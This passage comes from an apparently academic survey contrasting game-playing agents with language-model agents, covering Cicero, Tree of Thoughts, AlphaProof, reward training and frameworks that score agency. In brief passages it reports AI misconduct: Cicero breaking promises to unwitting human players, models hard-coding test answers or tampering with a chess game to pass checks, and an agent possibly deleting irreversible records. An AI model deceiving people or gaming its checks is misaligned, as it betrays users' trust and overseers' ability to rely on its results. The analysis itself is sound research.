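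Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't remove the difficulty. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to train a probe (a second program) to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The probe did no better than guessing. They conclude that networks can realise the same goal in too many different ways for a probe to recognise it. But goals are particularly hard to detect from raw parameters, and Bush and colleagues had more success with the activations of their Sokoban-playing agent.

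Rajcic and Søgaard's strongest objection is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and a tennis player may want to win or to win by a certain margin. The problem appears in MacDermott and colleagues' own results, where a narrower goal predicted the CliffWorld player's route better than the goal for which its policy was optimal. Experiments can distinguish between some goals. For example, a researcher can test whether a chess program aims for quick wins or just for wins by giving it positions in which the fastest win is also the riskiest. However, there will always be other goals that predict the same moves in every position tested so far. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions fit.

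## Systems that combine language models with search or reward

AlphaZero gets its goal from a rule for scoring finished games, while a language-model agent gets its goal from a prompt. Engineers have combined the two approaches in several ways, putting the goal in different parts of the system. In Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy, the goal is built into a planner, and a language model puts the plan into words. Other systems leave the goal in the prompt and either run a search program around the model or use reward to train the model to reach whatever goal the prompt states. The systems also differ in where feedback about success comes from and what they can use as a simulator.

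### A planner that negotiates

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for a majority of the supply centres on a map. Each turn, they negotiate in private pairs, where agreements are not binding, and then all move at once. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain why self-play alone is a poor way to learn the game. Some self-play methods approach an unbeatable strategy in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, but in a game with allies, self-play can produce conventions that no human partner shares. An earlier self-play program was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but did badly in games with several human players.

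Cicero, which Bakhtin and colleagues built at Meta, produces each message in five steps:

1. **Predict.** A model that learned from human games reads the board and the conversations, and estimates what each player will do.
2. **Correct the predictions.** The planner assumes that players also want good results, and adjusts the estimates accordingly.
3. **Choose.** The planner picks the orders with the highest expected value for Cicero, given what the others will probably do.
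4. **Write.** The language model receives these orders, and the orders that Cicero hopes the other player will give, and writes a message to fit them.
5. **Filter.** Other programs discard messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or lower Cicero's expected value.

The correction in the second step gives each action a a probability proportional to

τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

Here τ(a) is the probability from the imitation model, Q(a) is the action's expected value to that player, and λ sets how closely the planner sticks to the imitation model. Suppose an ally has promised support, and the imitation model gives the ally a 90% chance of keeping the promise and a 10% chance of attacking. If attacking is worth 0.1 more to the ally and λ is 0.05, the planner raises its estimate of the chance of an attack to 45%. If λ is 1, the estimate is only 11%.

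Cicero's goal of doing well at Diplomacy is in the value function behind these calculations. That function was trained through self-play with a penalty for departing from human play, much like AlphaStar's training. The language model learned only to write what a person with a given plan would write. When Bakhtin and colleagues gave it three plans for the same position, it wrote quite different messages to the same neighbours. Experts judged 93% of its messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% for a version given the game state but not the plan.

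Cicero writes each message from the orders it currently intends to give, so its promises are mostly sincere when it makes them. But it replans after every message, and only a small term in that calculation favours orders that fit the conversation. An order that is ten times less likely under the imitation model loses about 0.007 on the value function's scale, so Cicero can break a promise for a slightly better attack.

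Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who were not told they were playing a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Its messages were less far-sighted than its moves, because it modeled only how a message would affect the current turn, not how it would affect a relationship over the whole game.

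### Searching over a language model at run time

A language model normally writes its answer from left to right and can't revise a bad beginning. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used a search program to let GPT-4 try several beginnings. One test was the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four numbers, using each exactly once. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one answer is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

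Plain generation can fail at this puzzle on the first step. If the model begins with "4 + 9", it has 10, 13 and 13 left, which can't make 24, but it carries on writing. When GPT-4 wrote out its intermediate steps, it solved 4% of 100 fairly hard puzzles, and about 60% of its attempts had already failed after the first step.

Tree of Thoughts searches through the steps instead:

1. The model proposes several next steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
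2. The model rates each set of remaining numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It does this by trying a few calculations or noticing that the numbers are much too big or small. The program asks for three ratings of each.
3. The program keeps the five best-rated sets and repeats the process until one number is left.

This raised GPT-4's success rate to 74%, or to 45% when the program kept only the best-rated set at each step. Extra attempts alone don't explain the 74% rate, because picking the best of 100 ordinary attempts at each puzzle, already knowing the right answer, would give a success rate of only 49%.

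The number 24 in the prompt determines how the model evaluates outcomes, as the rule for scoring finished games does for AlphaZero. If the user asks for 36 instead, "4 + 9" becomes an excellent start, because all four numbers add up to 36, and the same model should now rate 10, 13 and 13 as "sure". A language-model agent that compares options in writing may ignore its own comparison, but here the search program always acts on the ratings. *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (2025) describes a similar scoring step in which the model writes its reasons before it gives a number, so the number can depend on those reasons.

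Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, applied search to an agent that uses websites. Its goal is an instruction such as finding the cheapest red Toyota below $2,000. GPT-4o proposes up to five actions, and the software carries them out. GPT-4o then looks at screenshots and judges whether the agent has succeeded (1 point), hasn't succeeded but is on course (0.5) or has failed (0). The page's score is the average of 20 such judgements. If six are successes, ten are on course and four are failures, the score is

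(6 × 1 + 10 × 0.5 + 4 × 0) / 20 = 0.55

The program explores the most promising pages first, and after examining at most 20 it goes to the one with the best score. Search increased the success rate on 910 tasks from 18.9% to 26.4%. In a test on 200 tasks, the agent succeeded at 37.0% with 20 judgements per page and 28.5% with one. It reached 43.5% when the benchmark's own check for success replaced GPT-4o's judgement, so better evaluation would have helped but left most of the failures.

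Koh and colleagues' web agent has no true simulator, so it has to carry out each action to see the result. To return to an earlier page, the software resets the test website and repeats the steps that led there. On a real shopping site, an order placed during the search might be delivered. They suggest blocking such actions or training a model to predict their results.

Both experiments used models that are several generations old. Newer models often try alternatives in their own reasoning, so they may gain less from an external search program.

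### Search outside and inside the model

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to supply everything a search needs. The model learned only from text records of chess, a chess variant with shuffled starting positions, Connect Four and Hex. Given a chess position and a move, it writes the new position, the legal moves and the chance of winning after each one. It learned these chances from Stockfish's evaluations, as Ruoss and colleagues' network did. On randomly generated boards that would never occur in normal play, it wrote the new position correctly 99.6% of the time.

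For external search, the researchers put this model inside an AlphaZero-style search program without the usual game engine, so the model served as simulator, policy and value function. If the model's output broke the required format, the program gave that position a value of minus infinity and searched other positions.

| Simulations per move | Estimated chess rating | Average time per search |
|---|---|---|
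| None | 2,923 | Not applicable |
| 100 | 2,988 | 40 seconds |
| 500 | 3,131 | 3 minutes |
| 2,000 | 3,209 | 12 minutes |

These ratings are rough estimates, because the scale is based on fast games and the search is much too slow to play them. Stockfish at level 20, with two seconds per move, reached 3,474 on the same scale.

For internal search, Schultz and colleagues fine-tuned the model on search trees written out as text. The model does the whole search in one output. It lists promising moves, writes the positions they lead to, evaluates the opponent's replies and carries the values back to the first move. In one example, it initially preferred a move to d6, but after looking one step further it found the only winning move, a capture on g6. Playing strength increased with the size of the tree it wrote, which suggests that the written search affected its choice of move.

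This model learned to compare the outcomes of its moves by imitating an engine's evaluations and examples of search, without any reward for winning. In chess, it is close to Butlin's hypothetical chatbot that acts instrumentally by comparing possible futures.

An engineer who wanted the system to lose would have to change the two versions in different ways. With external search, the engineer could reverse the model's values before the search program uses them. This would also change which moves the program examines, since it uses the same values to choose them. With internal search, the network itself carries the values back through the search tree and selects the move, so the engineer would probably have to retrain it. The model is built like a language model but never learned ordinary language, so neither version could follow an instruction to lose, and its goal is fixed like a game-playing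 agent's.

### A proof checker in place of game rules

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which combines a language model, search like AlphaZero's, and training on reward. AlphaProof works on mathematical statements in Lean, a formal language whose software can check every step of a proof. The state is what remains to be proved, and an action is the next step of the proof. Lean either rejects the step or returns what remains, and it detects when the proof is complete. It therefore serves as both the simulator and the source of the reward, as the rules of chess do for AlphaZero.

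The language model suggests proof steps, and the search explores them. When the search finds a proof that Lean accepts, the training program uses it to improve the model, so later searches start from better suggestions, as in AlphaZero.

AlphaProof and a separate geometry system solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a result Google DeepMind (2024) described as silver-medal level. A year later, language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language reached gold-medal standard. According to Nature Asia (2025), AlphaProof's developers acknowledge that it has limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

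AlphaProof's training always rewards proofs that Lean accepts, but the statement to prove or disprove changes with each problem. That statement is an input goal, and because it is written in a formal language, Lean can check exactly whether AlphaProof has succeeded. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches what a mathematician meant. If someone translates a problem badly and includes contradictory assumptions, Lean will accept a proof of anything from them, and AlphaProof will earn the same reward as for a real solution.

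### How reward changes a reasoning model

Developers train reasoning models in a similar way on problems with checkable answers, usually without a search program. One common method compares several replies to the same problem:

1. The model writes several replies, including its reasoning.
2. A program gives each reply a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training program subtracts the average reward of the group from each reply's reward. The result is the reply's advantage.
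4. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in replies with a positive advantage more likely and those in replies with a negative advantage less likely.

For each reply, the adjustment to the parameters θ is proportional to

advantage × ∇ ln p(reply | problem)

where ∇ ln p is the direction of change that would most increase the probability of that reply. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

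Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the puzzle with 4, 9, 10 and 13. Six replies begin with "4 + 9" and fail. Two begin with "13 − 9", and one of those reaches 24. The average reward is 1/8 = 0.125, so the correct reply has an advantage of 0.875 and each of the others has −0.125. The advantages add up to 0.875 − 0.125 = 0.75 for the two replies that begin with "13 − 9" and to −0.75 for the six that begin with "4 + 9". Training therefore makes "13 − 9" more likely as a first step, although the program never rewarded that step by itself and one of the two attempts that began with it failed.

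Now suppose the target is 24 in every training puzzle. The model could do well without using the number in the prompt. If a user then requested 36, the model might still avoid "4 + 9" and produce 24, just as the CoinRun agent ignored a coin in a new place. If the training puzzles have many different targets, a model that ignores the prompt will usually fail. Training on varied tasks therefore strongly favors taking the goal from the prompt, which AlphaZero's training never did.

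It is still unclear whether the model learns to pursue what the task asks for or whatever the checker accepts. Both goals earn the same reward when the checker is accurate, but they can lead to different behavior when it isn't. For example, if a programming task has only three tests, the model can pass them by writing the three expected answers into the program, and training would reward this shortcut as much as a real solution. The reasoning models that tampered with a chess game took a similar shortcut, though we can't tell from that experiment which part of training caused it.

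The same puzzle shows where each method evaluates an outcome:

| Method | How it attempts the puzzle | Where it evaluates an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Plain generation | Writes one solution from left to right | Nowhere that engineers built in |
| Search over the model | Tries several first steps and keeps the best-rated ones | In the model's ratings at run time, before each choice |
| Model trained with reward | Writes one reply, which may include several attempts | In the checker during training; at run time, only in the model's reasoning or inside the network |

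A reward-trained model might have learned only that "13 − 9" is a good way to start, which would be habitual control. Or it might write that 10, 13 and 13 can't make 24, then go back and try something else. That would be a small search, much like Schultz and colleagues' internal search, even if nobody showed the model examples of search trees. The final answer could be the same either way, so a researcher could test which the model is doing by changing the target from 24 to 36, or by changing the written reasoning partway through and checking whether the answer changes with it.

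Yao and colleagues compared plain generation with search but did not train a model on reward, so their success rates can't show which of the three methods works best.

### Instructions in game worlds

In *SIMA 2*, Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025) present a language-model agent that is built on Google's Gemini model and acts in three-dimensional video games. A user can give it goals in words or pictures and talk to it while it plays. AlphaStar always tries to win its match, whereas SIMA 2 might have to find a particular object or build something, regardless of what the game counts as success.

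SIMA 2 can also improve from its own experience in a new game. Gemini generates tasks and rewards the agent's attempts, so the agent can learn by trial and error without a built-in score. The reward depends on whether Gemini classifies the outcome in the game as a success. If it classifies a half-finished shelter as complete, training will reinforce the actions that left the shelter unfinished.

SIMA 2 learns from experience, as Silver and Sutton hoped agents would, but its reward depends partly on another model's evaluations. These evaluations let the agent practise almost any task that someone can describe. A proof checker or a game's score is much more reliable, but it can evaluate only one kind of success.

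### What happens to the original contrast

The systems can now be sorted by where the goal is when they act:

| System | Where the goal is | Source of feedback | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | The planner's value function | Self-play that stays close to human play | The rules of Diplomacy and predictions of the other players |
| Schultz and colleagues' models | The model's learned values | Stockfish's evaluations in training | The model itself |
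| Tree of Thoughts | The prompt | The model's own ratings | The model's written calculations |
| Koh and colleagues' web agent | The user's instruction | Judgements of screenshots | None; a test website that the software can reset |
| AlphaProof | The formal statement | Lean | Lean |
| Reasoning models | The problem in the prompt | A program that checks answers in training | None built in |
| SIMA 2 | The user's instruction | Includes Gemini's rewards for practice tasks | None built in; it acts in the game |

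Cicero exchanges messages with other players, but those messages cannot change its objective, which depends only on its own result. In one example, another player offered to withdraw if Cicero moved its forces out of Kiel and Holland. The message changed Cicero's prediction of that player's moves, but its planner rejected the proposal because it would have left Cicero too vulnerable.

Tree of Thoughts and the web agent keep the search but replace the fixed objective with a goal stated in a sentence. AlphaProof and reasoning models have both a fixed objective and a stated goal. Their training objective is always to reach the goal in the input, which changes each time. The fixed objective can therefore describe how a system learned, while the stated goal describes what it is doing now.

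It is more useful to divide these systems by whether a user can change their goal at run time or whether a new goal would require new values or new training. Cicero and the models from Schultz and colleagues contain language models but, like AlphaZero, fall in the second group. The others can accept a new goal at once, but they can pursue it reliably only if there is a way to measure their progress. That problem is largely solved for chess and formal proofs. Schultz and colleagues say that how to design good value functions for general conversation is still an open question.

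## Scores on published dimensions of agency

A system can pursue a goal effectively and still need people to start it, or have no effect on anything outside a game. Several groups of researchers therefore describe agency with a list of dimensions. Agenticness is the degree to which a system counts as an agent on such a list. Four of the lists apply to both game agents and language-model agents. The same system often scores differently from one list to another, partly because dimensions with similar names measure different things.

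### What the four frameworks measure

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
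- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on each other over time, or predictions about the distant future.

The paper's example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user has to type the queries, choose the papers and write the document. A more agentic system would need only the topic.

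In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues define how agentic a system is by how well it can adapt while pursuing complex goals in complex environments with little supervision. They divide this into goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability (how well the system reacts to unexpected circumstances) and independent execution (how reliably it works without human help).

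Dung distinguishes five dimensions of agency: goal-directedness (in the minimal and stronger senses described earlier), autonomy, efficacy, planning, and intentionality (the ability to act for reasons).

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Theirs is the only one of the four frameworks with numbered levels. They adapted their autonomy scale from the one engineers use for self-driving cars.

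| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | No goal | Can't do any task |
| 1 | Does a single task by itself | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks while a person stays ready to take over | One goal that needs a more complex sequence of actions | Closely related tasks, such as board games |
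| 3 | Does most tasks, with human input on critical decisions | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Several domains that require different abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks in certain circumstances | Balances and orders many subgoals, which may be difficult | Most domains of human mental work |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Also creates its own goals without limit and interprets vague objectives | All human mental work |

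Efficacy combines how much control a system has with how much its environment matters to people. A system can affect a mediated environment only through people who act on its output.

| Control over the environment | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

### The published ratings

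Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four systems, including AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, and Waymo's self-driving car:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, as a plain chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Under Dung's rule for comparing whole profiles, one system has higher agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Claude with tools has higher agency than AlphaGo by this rule, because the two tie on autonomy and Claude scores higher on the other three dimensions. The plain chatbot and AlphaGo can't be ranked, because the chatbot scores higher on efficacy, goal complexity and generality but lower on autonomy. Claude and the Waymo car can't be ranked either, since the car has more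 autonomy and efficacy but less generality.

### How firm the ratings are

Some of these scores are hard to reconcile with the definitions. Level 3 goal complexity requires a system to break a complex goal into subgoals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 3 because it responds sensibly to many complicated requests, but they also say that it lacks the reasoning to break sufficiently complex requests into subtasks. They may mean that it can break down moderately complex requests, but a 2 fits their description at least as well and would give ChatGPT-3.5 the same score as AlphaGo.

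AlphaGo's score of 2 for goal complexity is also questionable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that longer plans and more choices at each step make a goal more complex, and mention the enormous number of possible variations in Go. They also credit goal complexity with enabling superhuman play in Go and StarCraft. The score makes sense only if a goal's structure matters more than the difficulty of reaching it, since AlphaGo has a single aim and no built-in list of subgoals.

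Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo a 1 for efficacy, treating it as a constrained agent in a simulated environment, because it can't change the rules of Go and can affect only the results of games. But they also say that it shows complete mastery of its domain, and a game of Go is played for its result, which AlphaGo largely controls. Comprehensive impact, which means coming close to full control of an environment, would earn a 3 in a simulated one. The right rating depends on whether control means getting the intended outcome or having many ways to act. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention empowerment, or how much an agent can influence its own future inputs, as a possible measure, but they don't report a value for AlphaGo.

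The autonomy rating matters more. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo a 3 because people have to start and end its games, deal with technical problems and make sure it follows tournament procedure, but it needs no human input on critical decisions during a game. The Waymo car gets a 4 although people monitor it remotely and may help it in unusual situations. By the same standard, AlphaGo could also get a 4, because it makes every decision in certain circumstances, namely during a game. But if a whole game of Go counts as one task, AlphaGo does only a single task by itself, which is the definition of level 1.

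These changes affect the comparisons differently:

| Change to AlphaGo's published ratings | Compared with Claude with tools | Compared with the plain chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| None | Claude higher | Can't be ranked |
| Efficacy 3 | Claude higher | Can't be ranked |
| Autonomy 4 | Can't be ranked | Can't be ranked |
| Autonomy 1 | Claude higher | Chatbot higher |

A generous reader could also raise Claude's autonomy to 4 for simple jobs, such as looking up a price. This suggests one autonomy level per system may be too coarse. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) instead examines autonomy as a function of task complexity. It measures complexity by counting the meaningful steps in a workflow, because the raw number of actions depends heavily on how an agent works. An agent might do a five-step task alone but need help with a fifty-step one. AlphaGo's autonomy varies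 much less, since every game of Go is the same kind of task.

### Why the goal dimension can reverse

The same property can give a system a high score on one framework's goal dimension and a low score on another's. AlphaZero has exactly the kind of quantifiable objective that Chan and colleagues look for, because every game ends in a score of +1, 0 or −1. A language-model agent asked to organise a pleasant birthday party has no agreed score for pleasantness, so it is less likely to act as if it had a particular quantifiable objective. AlphaZero therefore scores higher on this dimension.

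The party scores much higher than chess under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of goal complexity. The agent has to choose a date, invite guests and order food, and these subgoals affect each other. It may also have to balance cost against quality and keep the party secret. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that such trade-offs and constraints make a goal more complex, and their top level includes the ability to interpret vague objectives. Most of the features that make the party hard to quantify also raise its complexity.

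However, the reversal depends on the task. If a user asks a language-model agent to make a failing test pass, the objective is as precise as winning at chess. Underspecification doesn't reverse in this way, because it concerns the method and not the goal. AlphaZero's engineers defined winning exactly but didn't tell the system which moves to play, so it scores high on both underspecification and goal-directedness.

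Shavit and colleagues' version of goal complexity combines how hard a goal would be for a person with how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. AlphaZero scores high on the first and low on the second, because beating Stockfish in a match is beyond any human player, but winning is the only goal AlphaZero can pursue. Shavit and colleagues say that agenticness is distinct from performance on a task and from the generality of a system's capabilities, but in practice their two criteria come very close to measuring those things.

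### Dung's tests of autonomy and efficacy

Dung counts a system as minimally autonomous if it can start behaving by itself, as the AI in a video game does. ChatGPT fails this test, as does a television, which someone has to switch on.

AlphaStar fits this description well because it acts continuously during a match, whether or not its opponent does anything. AlphaZero fits less clearly because it moves only on its turn, much as ChatGPT writes only after a user has written something. Dung lists game-playing reinforcement learning agents as minimally autonomous without distinguishing turn-based games from real-time ones. In either case, someone has to start the match. A language-model agent needs one request, after which the scaffold keeps calling the model until the task is finished. In this respect it resembles AlphaStar more than ChatGPT, and a scaffold that started it every morning would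 remove the need for a request.

According to Dung, a highly autonomous system also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in, and it can develop behaviors and goals that they didn't deliberately give it. AlphaZero learned its strategy from scratch, and Silver and colleagues found that it independently discovered the 12 most common human chess openings. But it has developed no new goals, unless tactical aims such as capturing a queen count. Language models also rely mostly on learning, though from text that people wrote. Their goals are weak evidence of autonomy when they come from users. GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to useless keys is better evidence, though still modest, because it may be a goal that nobody intended.

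For Dung, efficacy depends on how much help a system needs to affect the world. A system has no efficacy if a person has to carry out everything it suggests. It has low efficacy if it controls a physical or virtual environment while a person supervises and assists. To have high efficacy, it must act successfully on the physical world without human help or monitoring. A plain language model has no efficacy, and game-playing AI has low efficacy because its environment is only virtual.

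Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reverse the order, scoring ChatGPT-3.5 at 2 and AlphaGo at 1. If a doctor changes a treatment after reading a chatbot's answer, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count this as influence in a mediated environment. For Dung, the chatbot lacks efficacy because the doctor is involved. Both views are reasonable, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's is about how important the effects could be, while Dung's is about whether the system can bring them about by itself.

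AlphaZero probably has higher agency than a plain chatbot on Dung's dimensions, if writing about reasons isn't enough for intentionality. AlphaZero compares outcomes, acts on a virtual board and searches ahead, whereas the chatbot only produces text when prompted. These two kinds of system can't be ranked on the published levels, where the chatbot also scores for generality, a dimension Dung doesn't include.

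Neither account of efficacy has a category that fully fits language-model agents with command-line access. If such an agent deletes a company's customer records, the environment isn't mediated, because nobody has to act on the agent's output. It isn't simulated either, because the company may be unable to restore the records. But it also doesn't meet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's requirement for a physical environment, because the agent hasn't handled a tangible object. The physical category still seems the closest match, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are mainly concerned with lasting and irreversible effects.

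### Three systems on the four frameworks

None of the four frameworks includes ratings of AlphaZero, AlphaStar or a current language-model agent, so the ratings below are judgements based on each framework's wording. The language-model agent is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which worked out the unstated aims of the games in ARC-AGI-3. The ratings assume that it has a command line and web access. If it could act only inside ARC-AGI-3, its environment would be simulated and its efficacy would be no higher than 3.

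On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's numbered levels, the ranges are often wide:

| Dimension | AlphaZero | AlphaStar | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3–4: makes every move itself, but people start and supervise the game; 1 if a game is one task | 3–4: plays whole matches without help, but people start them; 1 if a match is one task | 3–4: finishes some games without help, but needs input on important decisions in open-ended work |
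| Efficacy | 1–3: has few ways to act, but largely controls the result | 1–3: has many ways to act, but only inside the game | 3–4: acts directly on computers, sometimes with lasting effects |
| Goal complexity | 2: one goal that needs a long sequence of moves | 2–4: one goal, but winning requires balancing the economy and fighting; nobody built in subgoals | 4: keeps track of many plans at once; working out unstated aims meets part of level 5 |
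| Generality | 1 for a trained network, 2 for the algorithm | 1: plays one game | 3–4: handles language, programs and unfamiliar games; a 4 would require most kinds of mental work |

AlphaZero is more general if the name refers to the algorithm than if it refers to one of its networks, each of which plays a single game. AlphaStar is narrower still. Boing Boing's *AI plays StarCraft II at "Grandmaster" level* (2019) notes that it had a separate network for each of the game's three races.

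Chan and colleagues don't define levels, so the ratings on their characteristics can only be rough:

| Characteristic | AlphaZero | AlphaStar | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | High: gets the rules but no advice on moves | Medium to high: chooses its own actions, but learned partly from human strategies | High: can start from a short request, even without knowing the rules |
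| Directness of impact | Low to high: nobody stands between its choice and the board, but it affects only a game | Low to high: acts directly, but only in a game | High: runs commands itself, unless the scaffold requires approval |
| Goal-directedness | High: plays to win, a result with an exact score | High: plays to win, though training also kept it close to human play | Low to high: depends on whether the request has a measurable result |
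| Long-term planning | High: searches ahead and learns from final results | High: learned from the results of whole matches | High: writes plans and updates them over many steps |

The directness score is a range because it depends on what counts as affecting the world. Chan and colleagues say that many factory robots are autonomous but lack agency, because they work only within the factory and affect only the intended product. AlphaZero is similarly confined, but unlike those robots, it finds its own methods. Chan and colleagues cite AlphaGo's surprising 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol as evidence that such systems can find solutions people wouldn't.

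Shavit and colleagues also do not specify the levels, but they give helpful examples. They say that a system that plays any board game expertly handles greater environmental complexity than one that plays only chess.

| Component | AlphaZero | AlphaStar | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal complexity | Low to high: its goal is very hard for people, but it has only one | Low to high: few people could match it, but it has only one goal | High: can pursue many kinds of goals, some of them difficult |
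| Environmental complexity | Low: fixed rules and nothing hidden | Medium: hidden information and real-time play, but only one game | High: many domains, outside tools and long tasks |
| Adaptability | Low to medium: copes with new positions but not new rules | Medium: copes with many human strategies but not new aims | High: learns how unfamiliar games work while playing them |
| Independent execution | High: needs no help during a game | High: played ranked matches by itself | Medium to high: depends on the length of the task and how easily it can check its work |

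AlphaStar's high rating for independent execution is based on its ranked matches, which Google DeepMind (2019) says it played on the same maps and under the same conditions as human players. Expert play is much weaker evidence of adaptability, as KataGo's losses to an unusual attack showed. AlphaZero's rating for adaptability is partly inferred from those losses.

Dung distinguishes minimal from high levels on some dimensions, which leaves the middle undefined:

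| Dimension | AlphaZero | AlphaStar | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | High: compares the outcomes of moves, though often with learned estimates | Minimal to high: reliably plays to win, but may not compare outcomes | Minimal to high: can compare outcomes in writing, but may not act on the comparison |
| Autonomy | Minimal to high: learned its strategy, but waits for its turn and has one main aim | Minimal to high: acts continuously, but always towards winning | Minimal to high: keeps working after one request, but gets its main goals from users |
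| Efficacy | Low: acts on a virtual board | Low: acts in a virtual battle | Low to high: acts without a go-between, but mainly on digital systems |
| Planning | Medium: searches many moves ahead, but only in its game | Minimal to medium: learned which actions help it win later, but has no built-in search | Medium to high: makes and revises plans for many kinds of tasks |
| Intentionality | None: can't reflect on its reasons | None: can't reflect on its reasons | None to partial: can criticise its reasons in writing, though this may not control what it does |

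AlphaZero's rating for planning is the easiest to justify. Dung says that knowing AlphaGo's search method is enough to know that it has some ability to plan. Dung would accept Astra's written reasoning as a clue to intentionality, but also suggests examining the system's internal representations. Nobody has yet examined Astra's representations for this purpose.

Astra equals or exceeds both game agents on most dimensions of every framework. But in each framework, a game agent might lead on one dimension: autonomy (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel), independent execution (Shavit and colleagues), or goal-directedness (Dung; Chan and colleagues). Under Dung's rule, one such lead is enough to prevent an overall ranking.

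### Profiles, totals and yes-or-no lines

Adding up each system's levels would rank every pair of systems. Under the published ratings, AlphaGo totals 7, the plain chatbot 10, Claude with tools 13 and the Waymo car 14. But defensible changes to three ratings would reverse the order of AlphaGo and the chatbot. AlphaGo's total would rise to 10 if its autonomy were rated 4 and its efficacy 3, and the chatbot's would fall to 9 if its goal complexity were rated 2.

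The total also depends on the weight of each dimension. If autonomy counts w times as much as each of the others, the published ratings give AlphaGo 3w + 4 and the chatbot 2w + 8, so AlphaGo scores higher when w is greater than 4. The frameworks give no value for w. Adding levels also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4, which is doubtful for a dimension like generality.

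Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale loses information by combining a system's degree of control and the type of environment it acts in into one score. A program with comprehensive control of a simulated game gets a 3, as does a robot with a few limited actions in a real room, though a safety inspector would want to distinguish between them.

Profiles preserve such differences, but they leave many pairs of systems unranked, and more so as dimensions are added. If two systems were equally likely to lead on each dimension, independently and without ties, one would lead on all four dimensions in one comparison out of eight (2 × (1/2)⁴), and on all five in one out of sixteen if a fifth were added. In practice the dimensions aren't independent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note, for example, that better reasoning can increase both autonomy and goal complexity, so clear rankings should be more common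 than this calculation suggests.

The choice of dimensions is also unsettled. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) adds temporal coherence (consistency across memory, context and intent). AlphaZero might score well on intent, because its aim doesn't change, but it has almost no memory to keep consistent. Lassiter and Bent's list follows Bent's *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025), which divides each dimension into threshold, intermediate and advanced levels.

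Lassiter and Bent collect numerical tests for each dimension, which could make profiles less dependent on judgement, but some tests suit only one kind of system. One index of tool use gives an agent +1 for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the sum by the number of opportunities to use tools. AlphaZero never has an opportunity to use tools, so its score would be 0/0, which is undefined. Treating this score as zero would be misleading, because it isn't evidence that AlphaZero is bad at using tools.

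A yes-or-no line would be simpler, and laws often need one. Dung allows for a line at minimal goal-directedness, but bacteria are above it, so it would exclude very few of the systems people argue about. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) says ChatGPT alone would not count as agentic, using characteristics much like those of Shavit and colleagues. Yet Shavit and colleagues say there is no clear line between agents and systems like GPT-4. They also describe Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, as an earlier kind of agentic system.

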